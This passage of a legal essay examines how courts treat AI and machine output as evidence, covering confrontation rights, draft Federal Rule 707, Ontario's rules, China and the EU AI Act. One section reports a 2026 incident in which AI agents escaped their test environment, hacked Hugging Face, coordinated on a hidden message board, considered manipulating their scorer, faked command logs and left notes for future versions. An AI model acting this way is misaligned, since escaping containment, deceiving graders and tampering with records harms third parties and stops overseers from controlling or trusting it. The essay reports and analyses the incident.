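*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) dealt more directly with a machine's output. An analyst had measured a driver's blood alcohol with a gas chromatograph, but he was on unpaid leave by the time of trial, so prosecutors called a colleague who had not seen the test. New Mexico's highest court had allowed this because the absent analyst had merely copied down the machine's number. The Supreme Court disagreed because his signed report also vouched that the sample had arrived with its seal intact and that he had followed the procedure.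 Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that the Court was not deciding whether a state could introduce raw machine data through an expert.

*Smith v. Arizona* then stopped prosecutors from getting around these rulings by having a new expert rely on the absent analyst's testimonial notes.

All of these rulings depend on a human analyst who wrote something down. In *Human Confrontation*, a Wake Forest Law Review article, Coleman (2026) imagines a case with no analyst, in which robots collect DNA at a murder scene, drones carry it away, machines test it, and a language model writes the report that names the suspect. Coleman points out that if machine statements are exempt, the police gain by automating work that an analyst would otherwise have to defend in court. Lower courts have mostly held that the right does not cover machine output, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

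Coleman would require the prosecution to produce a live human for any testimonial statement by a machine, or lose the evidence. Handing over the code would not be enough. Part of the reason is reliability, but Coleman also argues that the accused has a dignity interest in facing a person who stands behind the accusation, even if the machine never errs. At his treason trial in 1603, Sir Walter Raleigh demanded "Call my accuser before my face", and the *Crawford* Court treated the denial of that demand as the kind of abuse the right exists to prevent. Readers who value confrontation only as a way to catch errors will find this less persuasive, because a good validation study may catch more of them. They would still have to explain why the Court refused to let judges excuse a human witness even when they found her statement reliable.

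*Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a commentary on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, gives the example of a suspect's portrait that a machine draws from witness interviews. Lawyers can question a sketch artist about how he turned "thin face, about thirty" into a drawing, but nobody can question the machine about its biases.

### The proximate witness

The person who testifies for the machine is what Coleman calls a proximate witness, meaning the closest suitable human. Courts would consider how far that person took part in the process, understands the technology, can speak for all of its stages, and is responsible for the result. Here is how three possible witnesses to the shop robbery search compare:

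| Witness | Part in this search | Knowledge of the system | Stages the witness can speak for | Responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer who pressed the button | Chose the frame and ran it | Almost none | Input only | Slight |
| Vendor's engineer | None | Extensive | Design and testing | For the software |
| Face examiner who reviewed the candidates | Compared the faces and could reject the match | Good, if properly trained | Most of the search | For the match |

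The examiner is the best choice, perhaps with the engineer as a second witness, but the examiner would have to review the machine's answer properly. Coleman wants a reviewer with enough time and information, the authority to overturn that answer, and the willingness to use that authority. A supervisor who signs forty matches in a morning would not qualify. Courts could give the four considerations different weights or insist that one witness satisfy them all.

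The witness will not know everything, but the Supreme Court requires only an opportunity for effective cross-examination, which need not be perfect. Coleman thinks a defendant may gain when the witness admits ignorance in front of the jury. Requiring a witness may also be less of a burden than it sounds, because states can make defendants say before trial whether they want one, and many will not ask. If a defendant does object, an automated laboratory can often rerun the test with a human watching, provided it has kept the sample.

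The Draeger programmer's testimony in New Jersey exposed what two code reviews had missed, which supports Coleman's emphasis on knowledge. Seema Misra's trial weighs against it, because her lawyers could cross-examine a Fujitsu engineer but lacked the fault records to challenge him. A human witness probably helps most when the defense has the logs and test results before the witness testifies.

Relying on a reviewer has another weakness. An examiner who knows which face the software ranked first may see the resemblance she expects, as the FBI's examiners apparently did with Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint. Coleman acknowledges this tendency. A laboratory could reduce it by not showing the examiner the scores or the ranking before she compares the faces.

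Coleman expects that the rule, if courts adopted it, would lead to "confrontation by design", in which police laboratories and vendors build their systems so that somebody can answer for each result. A vendor would have reason to train examiners, document its error rates and make its software's steps easy to explain. But the rule would apply only to testimonial statements in criminal prosecutions. It may not cover an automated alert that sends officers to a shooting, because the alert is meant to deal with an emergency. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took that view in a 2023 case about a report from the gunfire detection system ShotSpotter.

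### When the logs belong to the company being sued

So far the AI output has come from the party that wants the court to believe it. The reverse happens when someone sues an AI company and uses logs from the company's own systems as evidence against it. California's suit against OpenAI may raise this issue.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Some of the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents left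 on an unsanctioned message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

The transcripts include each agent's chain of thought, the working text that a model generates between actions. One agent, while considering how to deceive the automated scorer, wrote, "Could strategically manipulate trajectory evidence?" If a human employee had written that in a memo, a plaintiff's lawyer would read it to the jury early in the trial.

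California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and "ignored or missed signs" before the attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the evidence, but it is fairly clear from the existing categories how the logs might be admitted.

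The outputs are probably not **admissions**. American courts let a party use its opponent's own statements against it, and federal courts extend this to statements by the opponent's agents and employees about their work. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because a legal agent is a person or organization that acts on another's behalf, and the leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as a tool. California's rule is narrower than the federal one and covers statements by people authorized to speak for the company. A business may still have to answer for a chatbot it offers to customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice about fares that its chatbot had given a passenger. But OpenAI never approved the message board, so it did not choose to speak to anyone through it.

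The logs are probably not statements in the hearsay sense either. Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts* explains that the state's hearsay rule requires a human speaker, so machine output usually escapes it. California would therefore not need a hearsay exception, only proof that the logs are what they appear to be, which would be easy to provide if OpenAI itself had handed them over. Under a rule like Bellin's, California would need an exception, and a court would have to decide whether thousands of hacking transcripts are routine business records.

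The accuracy of the logs is harder to establish, because some of the agents tampered with them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of a command. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" is shown printing "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes they found were small, obvious experiments. They also found that most transcripts were missing some activity. OpenAI copied the message board after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that agents had altered it, though they thought material alteration unlikely. Anyone certifying these logs as the product of a properly working computer would have to attach a lengthy explanation, and OpenAI's staff are best placed to write it.

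California may not need to prove that anything in the logs is true. It could offer them only to show that OpenAI's files contained warning signs. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been making improvised message boards since at least May. A judge or jury would still have to decide whether a company knows what its unread logs contain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. They reported that this model often made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. If California called Wijk or a colleague as an expert witness, OpenAI's lawyers could question them at length about relying on it.

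Statements written by OpenAI's people are simpler to use. Bonta says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in argues that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. That may have been meant to reassure customers, but it also raises the question of why the company tested the agents without those guardrails. The statement to Bonta's office and the one in the report are both ordinary admissions, which California can use against OpenAI but OpenAI generally cannot offer in its own favor.

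### The temptation to keep less

Any transcript that shows what went wrong can also help a plaintiff, whatever category of evidence it falls into. A company could respond by deleting logs sooner or never saving the reasoning text. Worse, it might train its models to write more innocent-sounding reasoning, which would no longer be a useful warning to the company's own staff. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. They also say they worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting but not their conclusions.

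Companies also have reasons to keep their logs. Engineers need them to find faults, and OpenAI's plan after the incident includes more monitoring of its models' reasoning. Once a company expects a lawsuit, a court can punish it for destroying evidence. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, have sent OpenAI a formal demand to preserve its records, as Park reported for Forkast. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* adds that the attorneys general were especially alarmed by notes an agent had left for its future versions.

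A preservation demand protects only records that exist, so it does not help if a company never stored the data, as with the German speed cameras. American aviation law deals with the temptation not to keep records by requiring airliners to carry flight recorders while keeping the safety board's accident reports out of damages suits. A similar rule for AI companies would require them to keep agent logs and give the same protection to outside investigators' conclusions. It would probably have to leave the logs open to plaintiffs, since otherwise the public would have to take the company's word for what its agents had done.

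## A category of its own, and the case for making none

American lawmakers gave flight recorders their own rules, and some scholars and lawyers think machine output in court needs its own rules too. Andrea Roth makes the fullest case in her 2017 article *Machine Testimony*. She argues that courts force machine output into classes that do not suit it by treating it as hearsay, a physical object or the method behind an expert's opinion. In her view, this approach sometimes works, but it is "intellectually incoherent" and gives jurors too little help in deciding whether to believe a machine.

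### Tests built for machines

Roth's premise is that some machine evidence depends on the credibility of its source, as a witness's testimony does. Jurors can watch the shop video and judge it themselves, but they have to take the face match on trust. Roth calls the machine counterpart to the dangers of hearsay "black box dangers", meaning errors by people or machines that make an output false by design, inarticulate or analytically unsound.

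A face search could have all three problems. A vendor might set the software to return a name every time because police dislike empty results. A score of 0.91 might be correct and still mislead a juror who takes it for a probability. And the software might have been trained on faces that look little like those in the police database.

Roth then sets out several kinds of safeguard. In the robbery case they might work like this:

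| Roth's safeguard | What it could mean for the face search |
| --- | --- |
| Protocols for design, input and operation | The police follow written rules on image quality and cropping, fixed before the search |
| Pretrial disclosure and access | The defense gets the full candidate list and can run its own searches on the same version |
| Authentication and reliability rules | The prosecutor proves the error rate for similar footage |
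| Impeachment and courtroom testing | The defense tells the jury about earlier false matches, or repeats the search with another frame |
| Jury instructions | The judge explains what the score does not mean |
| Corroboration rules | The match alone cannot support a conviction |

The protocols are the most unusual item, because they would apply before anyone knew whether there would be a trial. The corroboration rule would have to require evidence that the police obtained independently of the match, since a match can influence a later witness identification.

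Roth also thinks a machine source can be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment, but for her the right to confront it means a real opportunity to attack its credibility. Giving a defendant the software, its error history and a chance to test it might be enough for Roth, while Coleman would still insist on a live human who answers for the result.

Roth's 2023 essay makes a machines-only category harder to defend. She argues that evidence law relies too much on cross-examination, and her examples include information from animals, eyewitnesses who identify a suspect and experts who use a testable method. A sincere eyewitness who picks the wrong man will still sound sure under questioning. If the problem is that questioning does not expose certain errors, the law might do better to group evidence by how its errors can be found, and a category for machines alone would be too narrow. Even so, machines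 are a practical place to start, because a laboratory can run a face search ten thousand times on photographs with known answers, which nobody can do with an eyewitness.

### American calls for a separate standard

Several American commenters on draft Rule 707 wanted standards written for machines instead of the Rule 702 test. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) packet quotes a call for the committee to define "admissibility standards for machine opinions" itself. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' trial lawyers, took the same view in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) and noted its "rare agreement" with the corporate defense group LCJ. The association doubts that anyone can show that a learning system is the product of reliable principles when even its designers cannot explain how it reaches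 its answers.

Only one of these critics proposed a different test. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) would admit the output of predictive and generative programs only on "clear and convincing" proof, preferably from an expert, that the program is reliable, sufficient and relevant to the case. That standard lies between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". The foundation gives the example of a plaintiff's lawyer who has an untrained person feed economic data into a program, which produces an analysis showing that a merger would harm competition. The analysis sounds like an economist's testimony and costs far less, and the jury cannot tell that the arithmetic is wrong. The foundation believes "more likely than not" is enough for a human expert only because the other side can cross-examine her.

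The foundation misstates the published draft's test when it says a judge could admit output with 60 percent confidence that it is fully accurate. The test concerns the reliability of the method and does not require a perfect output. This mistake does not undermine the foundation's argument about cross-examination. But a higher standard of proof only makes the judge more certain of the error rate, without settling what rate is acceptable. If a vendor proves beyond any doubt that its software names the wrong person once in fifty searches, the judge still has to decide whether that is good enough. The foundation's phrase "free from substantial error" does not set an acceptable rate.

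A separate standard would also let a party choose which test applies by deciding whether to call an expert, so the committee kept the Rule 702 conditions. The foundation might not object to this, since its stricter test would push parties toward calling experts.

### China's list of evidence types

In 2012, China's legislature added electronic data to the types of evidence listed in the country's criminal and civil procedure codes, effective January 1, 2013. Chinese lawyers have generally treated these lists as complete, so an item that fits none of the types may not count as evidence. The criminal procedure code lists physical evidence, documents, witness testimony, victims' statements, statements by the accused, expert opinions, records of inspections and similar procedures, and, as a single type, audio-visual material and electronic data.

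Courts had been accepting emails and chat logs for years, usually as documents or audio-visual material. The amendments settled which category such evidence belonged to but did not say how to test it. In 2016 the Supreme People's Court, the national prosecutors' office and the Ministry of Public Security issued detailed rules for criminal cases, which told investigators to seal original devices, compute hash values and document how they had collected the data. Rules for civil cases that took effect in 2020 go a little further, telling judges to consider whether the computer system was working normally and had effective means of catching errors. Most of these rules concern integrity, as India's certificate does, and the questions about normal operation resemble England's old section 69.

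The new type, electronic data, does not clearly cover AI output. The 2016 rules define it as data created during the events of the case. The shop video meets that definition, but the police ran the face search afterwards. "Expert opinion" does not fit well either, because a human expert has to sign it. (The 2012 amendments renamed this type from "expert conclusions" to remind judges that they may disagree.) In 2021 the Supreme People's Court let criminal courts use reports from people with specialized knowledge when no accredited institution handles the question. An analyst can sign a report on a large data set and submit it under that rule.

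Chinese scholars have argued about the remaining gap since the late 2010s, at first under the name "big data evidence". Some would extend the category of electronic data to cover analysis as well as records. Others would treat the output as a kind of expert opinion, so that a person is responsible for it. A third group wants a new type of evidence for AI, with its own tests for training data and algorithms, and some would allow evidence that fits none of the listed types. The debate could affect the law, because the legislature put another revision of the criminal code on its five-year plan in 2023.

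The list makes a new category more urgent in China than in the United States, where judges can consider any relevant item unless a rule excludes it. But China's experience suggests that a category has little effect until someone attaches tests to it, and that people then design products to pass those tests. Chinese companies sell services that hash and timestamp web pages for use in court, and a 2018 Supreme People's Court rule for the country's internet courts mentions blockchain. The electronic-data rules gave face-search vendors no similar reason to measure false matches.

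### Ontario's two pillars

Ontario has gone further than any American rule-maker toward tests specifically for AI output. Its draft rules cover only civil cases, so they would apply to the face match if the shop sued the named man for the stolen money, but not if the state prosecuted him. In its *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure relating to evidence* (2025), the Law Commission of Ontario expects the civil rules to become the foundation for criminal ones.

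A subcommittee chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers of the province's Court of Appeal published four proposals in July 2025. The first defined AI. The second required anyone offering AI-generated evidence to identify the software and the categories of its training data, and to supply proof that the output was "valid and reliable". The third dealt with suspected fakes. The fourth set conditions for output that would count as expert evidence if it came from a person. These combined Canada's existing tests for experts, such as relevance and necessity, with three conditions much like those of Rule 702, each with the word "valid" added.

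The commission, the province's law reform agency, supported all four but found weaknesses in the second. A party could "identify" a program by giving its name, from which an opponent would learn almost nothing. "Valid" might mean only that a system is operating as its designers intended. The face search would be valid in that sense even if it named the wrong man. The commission also worried about people without lawyers, who would have no realistic chance of contesting a claim of validity. It proposed that judges consider access to justice whenever they apply the rules, and that a party who enhances a recording with AI also hand over the original.

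The committee then rewrote the draft. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, describes the new version based on a summary Lauwers provided in October, which has two main parts. The committee had sent what Lauwers called a "seriously amended set of rules" to the attorney general, and Lauwers expected revised text in November.

The first provision covers acknowledged AI output. It lets a court require the proponent to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to provide evidence of validity and reliability. The drafters single out bias in the sample behind the system and bias of the kind that Ontario's human rights law forbids. Under the second provision, material that turns out to be undisclosed AI content is presumptively inadmissible.

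The new first pillar is broader than the 2025 proposal because it adds inputs and prompts, which matter a great deal for chatbots. It is also weaker, because the 2025 proposal said that a party "shall" identify its software, while under the summary a court "may" require this. An experienced litigator will ask the judge to use that power, but someone representing herself against an insurer, the kind of person the commission had in mind, may not know that it exists.

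The drafters had the most trouble with prompts. In Lauwers's example, an employer could ask a chatbot to compare a worker's productivity with that of her colleagues, or to compare her *lack* of productivity. The second question is likely to produce a worse answer. But prompts can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, and solicitor-client privilege may protect them. The draft therefore lets the judge decide whether to order disclosure, and a party who keeps its prompts secret risks having the evidence excluded. That seems fair, and it would have dealt with the expert in *Matter of Weber*, who could not remember what he had typed. One gap is that a party could ask the question ten ways, keep the most helpful answer and disclose only one innocent-looking prompt. A judge would need to see the whole session to notice.

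The second pillar gives parties a strong reason to disclose their use of AI, though it may surprise people who used AI unknowingly. On a strict reading, someone whose phone sharpened a photograph before saving it has offered undisclosed AI content.

The word "acknowledged" also needs care. Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026) credits the term to Maura Grossman, a research professor at the University of Waterloo, and explains it as content from AI systems that are based on good science and open to scrutiny, such as accident reconstruction tools. A judge who started from that explanation would assume what the proponent is supposed to prove. The October summary is safer because it covers anything a party discloses as AI output, whatever its quality.

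The first pillar would make records of training data a selling point for companies that sell AI tools to Ontario businesses, since a customer who cannot answer the judge's questions may have its evidence excluded. It would do less to encourage independent testing because Lauwers's summary, unlike the draft note to Rule 707, does not mention access for outside evaluators.

### The case for leaving the rules alone

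The Justice Department is the most prominent opponent of a new American rule. In a letter quoted by Law360, it said Rule 707 "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already apply to AI evidence, and that the rule is "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". In May its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that the department would rather have no Rule 707 than the revised version.

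Recent cases give this position some support. Judges excluded or discounted the enhanced video in *Puloka*, the Copilot figures in *Weber* and the AI-decrypted messages in *Gogic*, all without a rule written for AI. But these results depended on close scrutiny of the evidence. The prosecutors in *Puloka* had a forensic video analyst, and the judge in *Weber* tested Copilot himself. A defendant with an overworked lawyer, before a judge who takes AI output at face value, would have neither advantage.

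Ontario has had a milder version of the same debate. The Toronto Lawyers' Association told Lauwers's subcommittee in September 2025 that the province's current rules, statutes and case law can already be read to cover AI output. Its president, Anna Wong, pointed out that people doctored photographs long before AI and that courts have rules for that. She said the association did not oppose the change but questioned whether it was necessary yet, according to Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes*.

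The American Association for Justice asked the committee to pause and redraft the rule, though it accepts that learning systems may need one. It objected to the burden of the published text, which would have covered doorbell cameras, location data, electronic health records and the logging devices that record a trucker's hours and mileage. A trucker hurt in a crash might have had to prove the science behind his logging device before he could testify about his injuries. The association also made the shrewd point that a rule-maker can widen a narrow rule later more easily than it can repeal one that went too far.

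The Washington Legal Foundation's position also differs from the Justice Department's, because the foundation never called the danger imaginary. Bellin's position differs too, since his abstract on Legal Theory Blog says American rules are mostly adequate but need one repair.

Without a new rule, judges could change what they require as the technology changes, which no drafting committee can do quickly. But vendors could not tell what a court would require, since one judge might insist on a validation study and the next might accept the officer's word.

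### How common is the problem?

Shapiro said the use of AI output without an expert was an anticipated problem that had not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, speaking for federal defenders, told the same meeting that they were already seeing such evidence in their cases. According to Furman, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed with Owens and said the problem was most pressing in criminal cases. Civil and criminal litigators have warned that judges are accepting AI evidence at face value, Law360 reports.

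*Gogic* is awkward for the department because its own prosecutors offered the AI-processed messages, but the judge stopped them without a new rule. The Tennessee wind report, which the judge called "raw data", is better evidence that a new rule is needed. Two cases don't show how often the problem arises, though. More than nine in ten federal convictions come from guilty pleas. A defendant who pleads guilty after seeing a face match in the prosecution's file never tests the match in court, and no opinion records that it mattered.

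The best-known figure in the debate is that 15 judges out of 931 had met a deepfake challenge. It comes from a Federal Judicial Center survey of all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, 45 percent of whom replied. The center is the research agency of the federal courts. The figure does not settle whether AI outputs need their own category, because the question concerned suspected fakes. A judge who had admitted a hundred facial recognition matches through police officers' testimony, with no one alleging forgery, would have truthfully answered no.

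The survey is also a limited measure of fakes. It counted challenges, so it missed every fake that nobody noticed. One respondent described a defendant who had fabricated audio-visual evidence that led to another person's indictment. The fabrication came up only at sentencing, after a guilty plea to obstruction of justice, so no court ruled on it as an evidence dispute. Even among judges without such experience, a narrow majority favored an amendment on deepfakes.

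The Justice Department has also been preparing a survey of administrative law judges, who decide matters such as disability benefits, about fabricated evidence. The department hoped for results in September 2026. Neither survey would show how often courts admit AI conclusions through a lay witness or a certificate. Defenders' offices could find out by searching their own case files for face matches and phone-analysis reports and noting whether anyone had asked for an expert.

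Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the years before any rule could take effect may reveal whether the problem is big enough to justify one. They can do so only if someone collects the information. Criminal courts left Horizon's faults largely unexamined for well over a decade, and for most of that time the small number of successful challenges looked like proof that the system worked.

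### What would count as AI?

A new category needs a boundary, and both American attempts have trouble with ordinary examples. Here is how the 2025 phrase, "machine-generated evidence", and the 2026 definition, with its "predictions, recommendations or decisions", apply to some familiar outputs:

| Output | "Machine-generated" | Statutory definition of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spreadsheet total of unpaid invoices | Yes | No, since adding up is none of the three |
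| Spreadsheet forecast of lost profits | Yes | Arguably, as a prediction |
| Distance on an online map | Yes | Doubtful, though the software recommends a route |
| Breath-test result | Yes, unless the device is a "simple scientific instrument" | Doubtful, though the device decides whether its readings agree |
| Chatbot's answer about who robbed the shop | Yes | Probably, as a prediction |
| Chatbot's summary of a message thread | Yes | Doubtful, since a summary is not clearly any of the three |

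The first phrase is far too broad. The committee's reporter observed that "machine" covers everything from fax machines to bulldozers. The exemption for simple instruments was little help because, as the Washington Legal Foundation pointed out, it didn't say what they should be simple compared to. A pocket calculator is simple compared to a supercomputer but complicated compared to an abacus. The foundation also asked whether today's AI tools would eventually seem simple enough to be exempt.

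The statutory definition is too narrow in one important place, because it does not mention generated text or images. Congress enacted it in early January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. The newer definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adds "content" to the list, and the Law Commission of Ontario recommended it to Lauwers's subcommittee along with a review every two years. A rule should not need a lawyer to argue that everything a chatbot writes is a prediction because it predicts each next word. The Justice Department also objects to the statutory definition because the department uses a different definition of AI.

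Much of this uncertainty doesn't matter, because draft Rule 707 applies only when a witness who gave the same conclusion would have to satisfy Rule 702. A witness needs no expertise to add up invoices, so the rule doesn't cover the total, however the spreadsheet is classified. It does cover the lost-profits forecast, and should, because an accountant who offered the forecast would have to defend her assumptions. The map distance is exempt as a fact a court can accept without proof, though Shapiro considers that exemption too subjective to rely on. Roth expects a transition period while courts settle which technologies qualify.

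The American Association for Justice preferred an alternative that the committee had discussed in November 2025. It was limited to machine learning, meaning systems that improve from data without explicit programming. That covers the face search and the chatbot. It might well leave out the DNA programs that contradicted each other in the Hillary murder case, since people wrote their statistical models by hand. It would certainly leave out Horizon, as would any sensible definition of AI. The association also suggested an exemption for instruments in routine use, which would have exempted Horizon too, because the Post Office used it routinely.

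The choice of boundary also affects how companies describe their products. If the stricter test depends on the word "AI", a vendor can promote its software to police chiefs as artificial intelligence and have its engineer tell the judge that it is ordinary statistics. A test based on the kind of conclusion the software reaches would apply however the vendor described it, and the committee's draft already contains most of that test.

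## The European Union: regulate the system and leave the weight to the judge

No EU law assigns AI output to a class of evidence, so EU lawmakers have avoided much of the argument over boundaries. National law determines what evidence a court may hear, and in most member states judges weigh nearly all relevant evidence freely. The EU treaties allow common minimum rules on criminal evidence, mainly so that courts in one country can use evidence gathered in another, but legislators have made little use of that power. Instead, they have set requirements for AI systems and imposed duties on the companies that make them and the authorities that use them.

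The best argument for this approach is that it applies before trial. A rule of evidence has no effect until someone offers the output at trial. By then, the man identified by the face search may have spent weeks in custody. In Germany, he may have accepted a penal order, a conviction by post that becomes final unless he objects. Draft Rule 707 would not help if the police had used the match only as a lead, whereas a duty to log searches applies as soon as an officer runs one. A regulator can also examine a vendor's documents once, so that judges in separate trials need not each start from nothing. And since no category of evidence carries lighter duties than another, a prosecutor gains little by calling the match a document instead of an opinion.

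This argument depends on the vendor's information reaching the judge and the accused, which EU law does not fully ensure.

### Which tools count as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One way a system becomes high-risk is by having a use listed in an annex to the Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces. Four entries bear on evidence:

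- **Point 1(a)** covers remote biometric identification, which includes the face search.
- **Point 6(c)** covers tools that police or prosecutors use "to evaluate the reliability of evidence" in criminal cases.
- **Point 7(c)** covers tools that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, including by assessing evidence.
- **Point 8(a)** covers tools that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts.

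Point 6(c) sounds as if it covers most forensic software, but the European Commission reads it narrowly. AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a page on the Commission's help site, gives these examples:

| Police tool | High-risk? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfake detector for camera footage | Yes | It assesses whether evidence is authentic |
| Program that rates a witness's credibility | Yes | It assesses how reliable a source is |
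| Image enhancement | No | It prepares material that human experts then examine |
| Matching marks on a bullet to a database | No | It searches a database for similarities |
| Detection of speeding cars | No | It is not among the listed uses |
| Gunshot detection | No | It analyzes sounds, not people |

The Commission distinguishes software that judges evidence from software that produces it. That is a fair reading of the words "evaluate the reliability", but it oddly exempts the tools that produce evidence from duties that apply to the tools that check it. The program that sharpened the video in *Puloka* would not be high-risk on this reading. Nor would bullet-matching software, although it compares two marks and reports a likely match, much as the face search does with faces. The face search is high-risk only because biometrics has its own entry.

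These examples could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Point 8(a) may cover more than the tools judges use themselves. Continental judges often appoint the expert, so software that a court-appointed examiner uses to interpret facts could count as a tool used on the court's behalf, though the same software used by a defendant's private expert would not. A developer can also avoid the high-risk duties if its system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting financial records before someone checks them, and does not profile people.

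### What the vendor must record and disclose

The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, *Article 12, EU AI Act* requires the logs to record at least when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The man in the robbery case could establish which frame the officer used and who confirmed the match. He would be better off than most German drivers, whose speed cameras may discard the data they need. But the logs need not include the score, the threshold or the other candidates. A vendor might also comply by recording the database's name without preserving its contents from that day. Vendors and police must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, and a robbery trial can easily start later than that.

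The vendor must also supply instructions for use. These state the system's intended purpose (which is close to its stated function), its accuracy in testing, and known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they also describe its performance for particular groups of people and the kind of input it needs. Police must follow the instructions, so an officer who searched with a frame below the vendor's minimum quality would break the law as well as weaken the evidence. Before anyone was charged, the police would have much of the information that the American drafters want a judge to examine. The Act gives the instructions to the police but not to the defendant. Vendors must register most high-risk systems in a public EU database, but police face-search systems go in a section that the public cannot see.

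The accuracy duty is the weakest of the three. The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure, and the vendor must declare that level in the instructions. A vendor could declare a false match rate measured on pairs of photographs, which is a poor guide to the error rate in searches of a large database.

Technical standards were supposed to supply the missing detail, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management. Biometrics is the only use in Annex III that can require an outside assessment, so the developer of a deepfake detector for the police checks its own compliance.

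Article 26 contains the rules closest to a law of evidence, and they apply to police searches of recorded footage. Police must get authorization for a targeted search beforehand or within 48 hours, with some exceptions (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). One exception covers the first identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offense, so the shop search may not need authorization. Police also may not take a decision that has a harmful legal effect on someone based on the output alone, and they must document every use in the relevant police file (SpringLex, 2024).

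The ban on relying solely on the output resembles the corroboration rule in Andrea Roth's list of safeguards and has the same weakness, since a witness identification influenced by the match would satisfy it. The duty to document the search is more useful, because it lets the accused learn that the search took place. The Act itself opens these records only to regulators, but a 2012 EU directive on information in criminal proceedings partly fills this gap by giving suspects access to the material evidence that the authorities hold for or against them.

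### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates now in force are:

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| February 2, 2025 | Most of the Act's bans on particular AI practices |
| August 2, 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the right to an explanation |
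| December 2, 2027 | Duties for the uses in Annex III, including face search |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last date matters for evidence because police forces keep software for years. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to later copies of the same model. A vendor that sells one copy of a face-search model in November 2027 could sell the same model to a police force in 2029, and neither would have to meet the duties until August 2030. The rule gives the vendor a reason to avoid significant design changes, even those that would reduce false matches.

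The amendments collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leave the articles on logging, instructions, accuracy and police use unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. The delay is the change that matters to someone the police identify by face search in 2026.

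### Scores, decisions and explanations

Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision made using an AI system have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from whoever used it, according to the text on activeMind.legal's *Article 86*. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can restrict this right, and governments will probably do so for criminal investigations.

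The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but the article's current effect is uncertain. Article 86 covers decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III, and the article that classes those systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A bank or police force could therefore argue that nobody can use the right yet. A claimant could reply that legislators postponed other parts of the Act and deliberately left this one in place.

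BEUC, the European consumer federation, campaigned for the right to explanation. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing the reasons. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, predicts that the right will have limited practical effect, partly because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains a similar one. Two GDPR rulings show what such a right can achieve.

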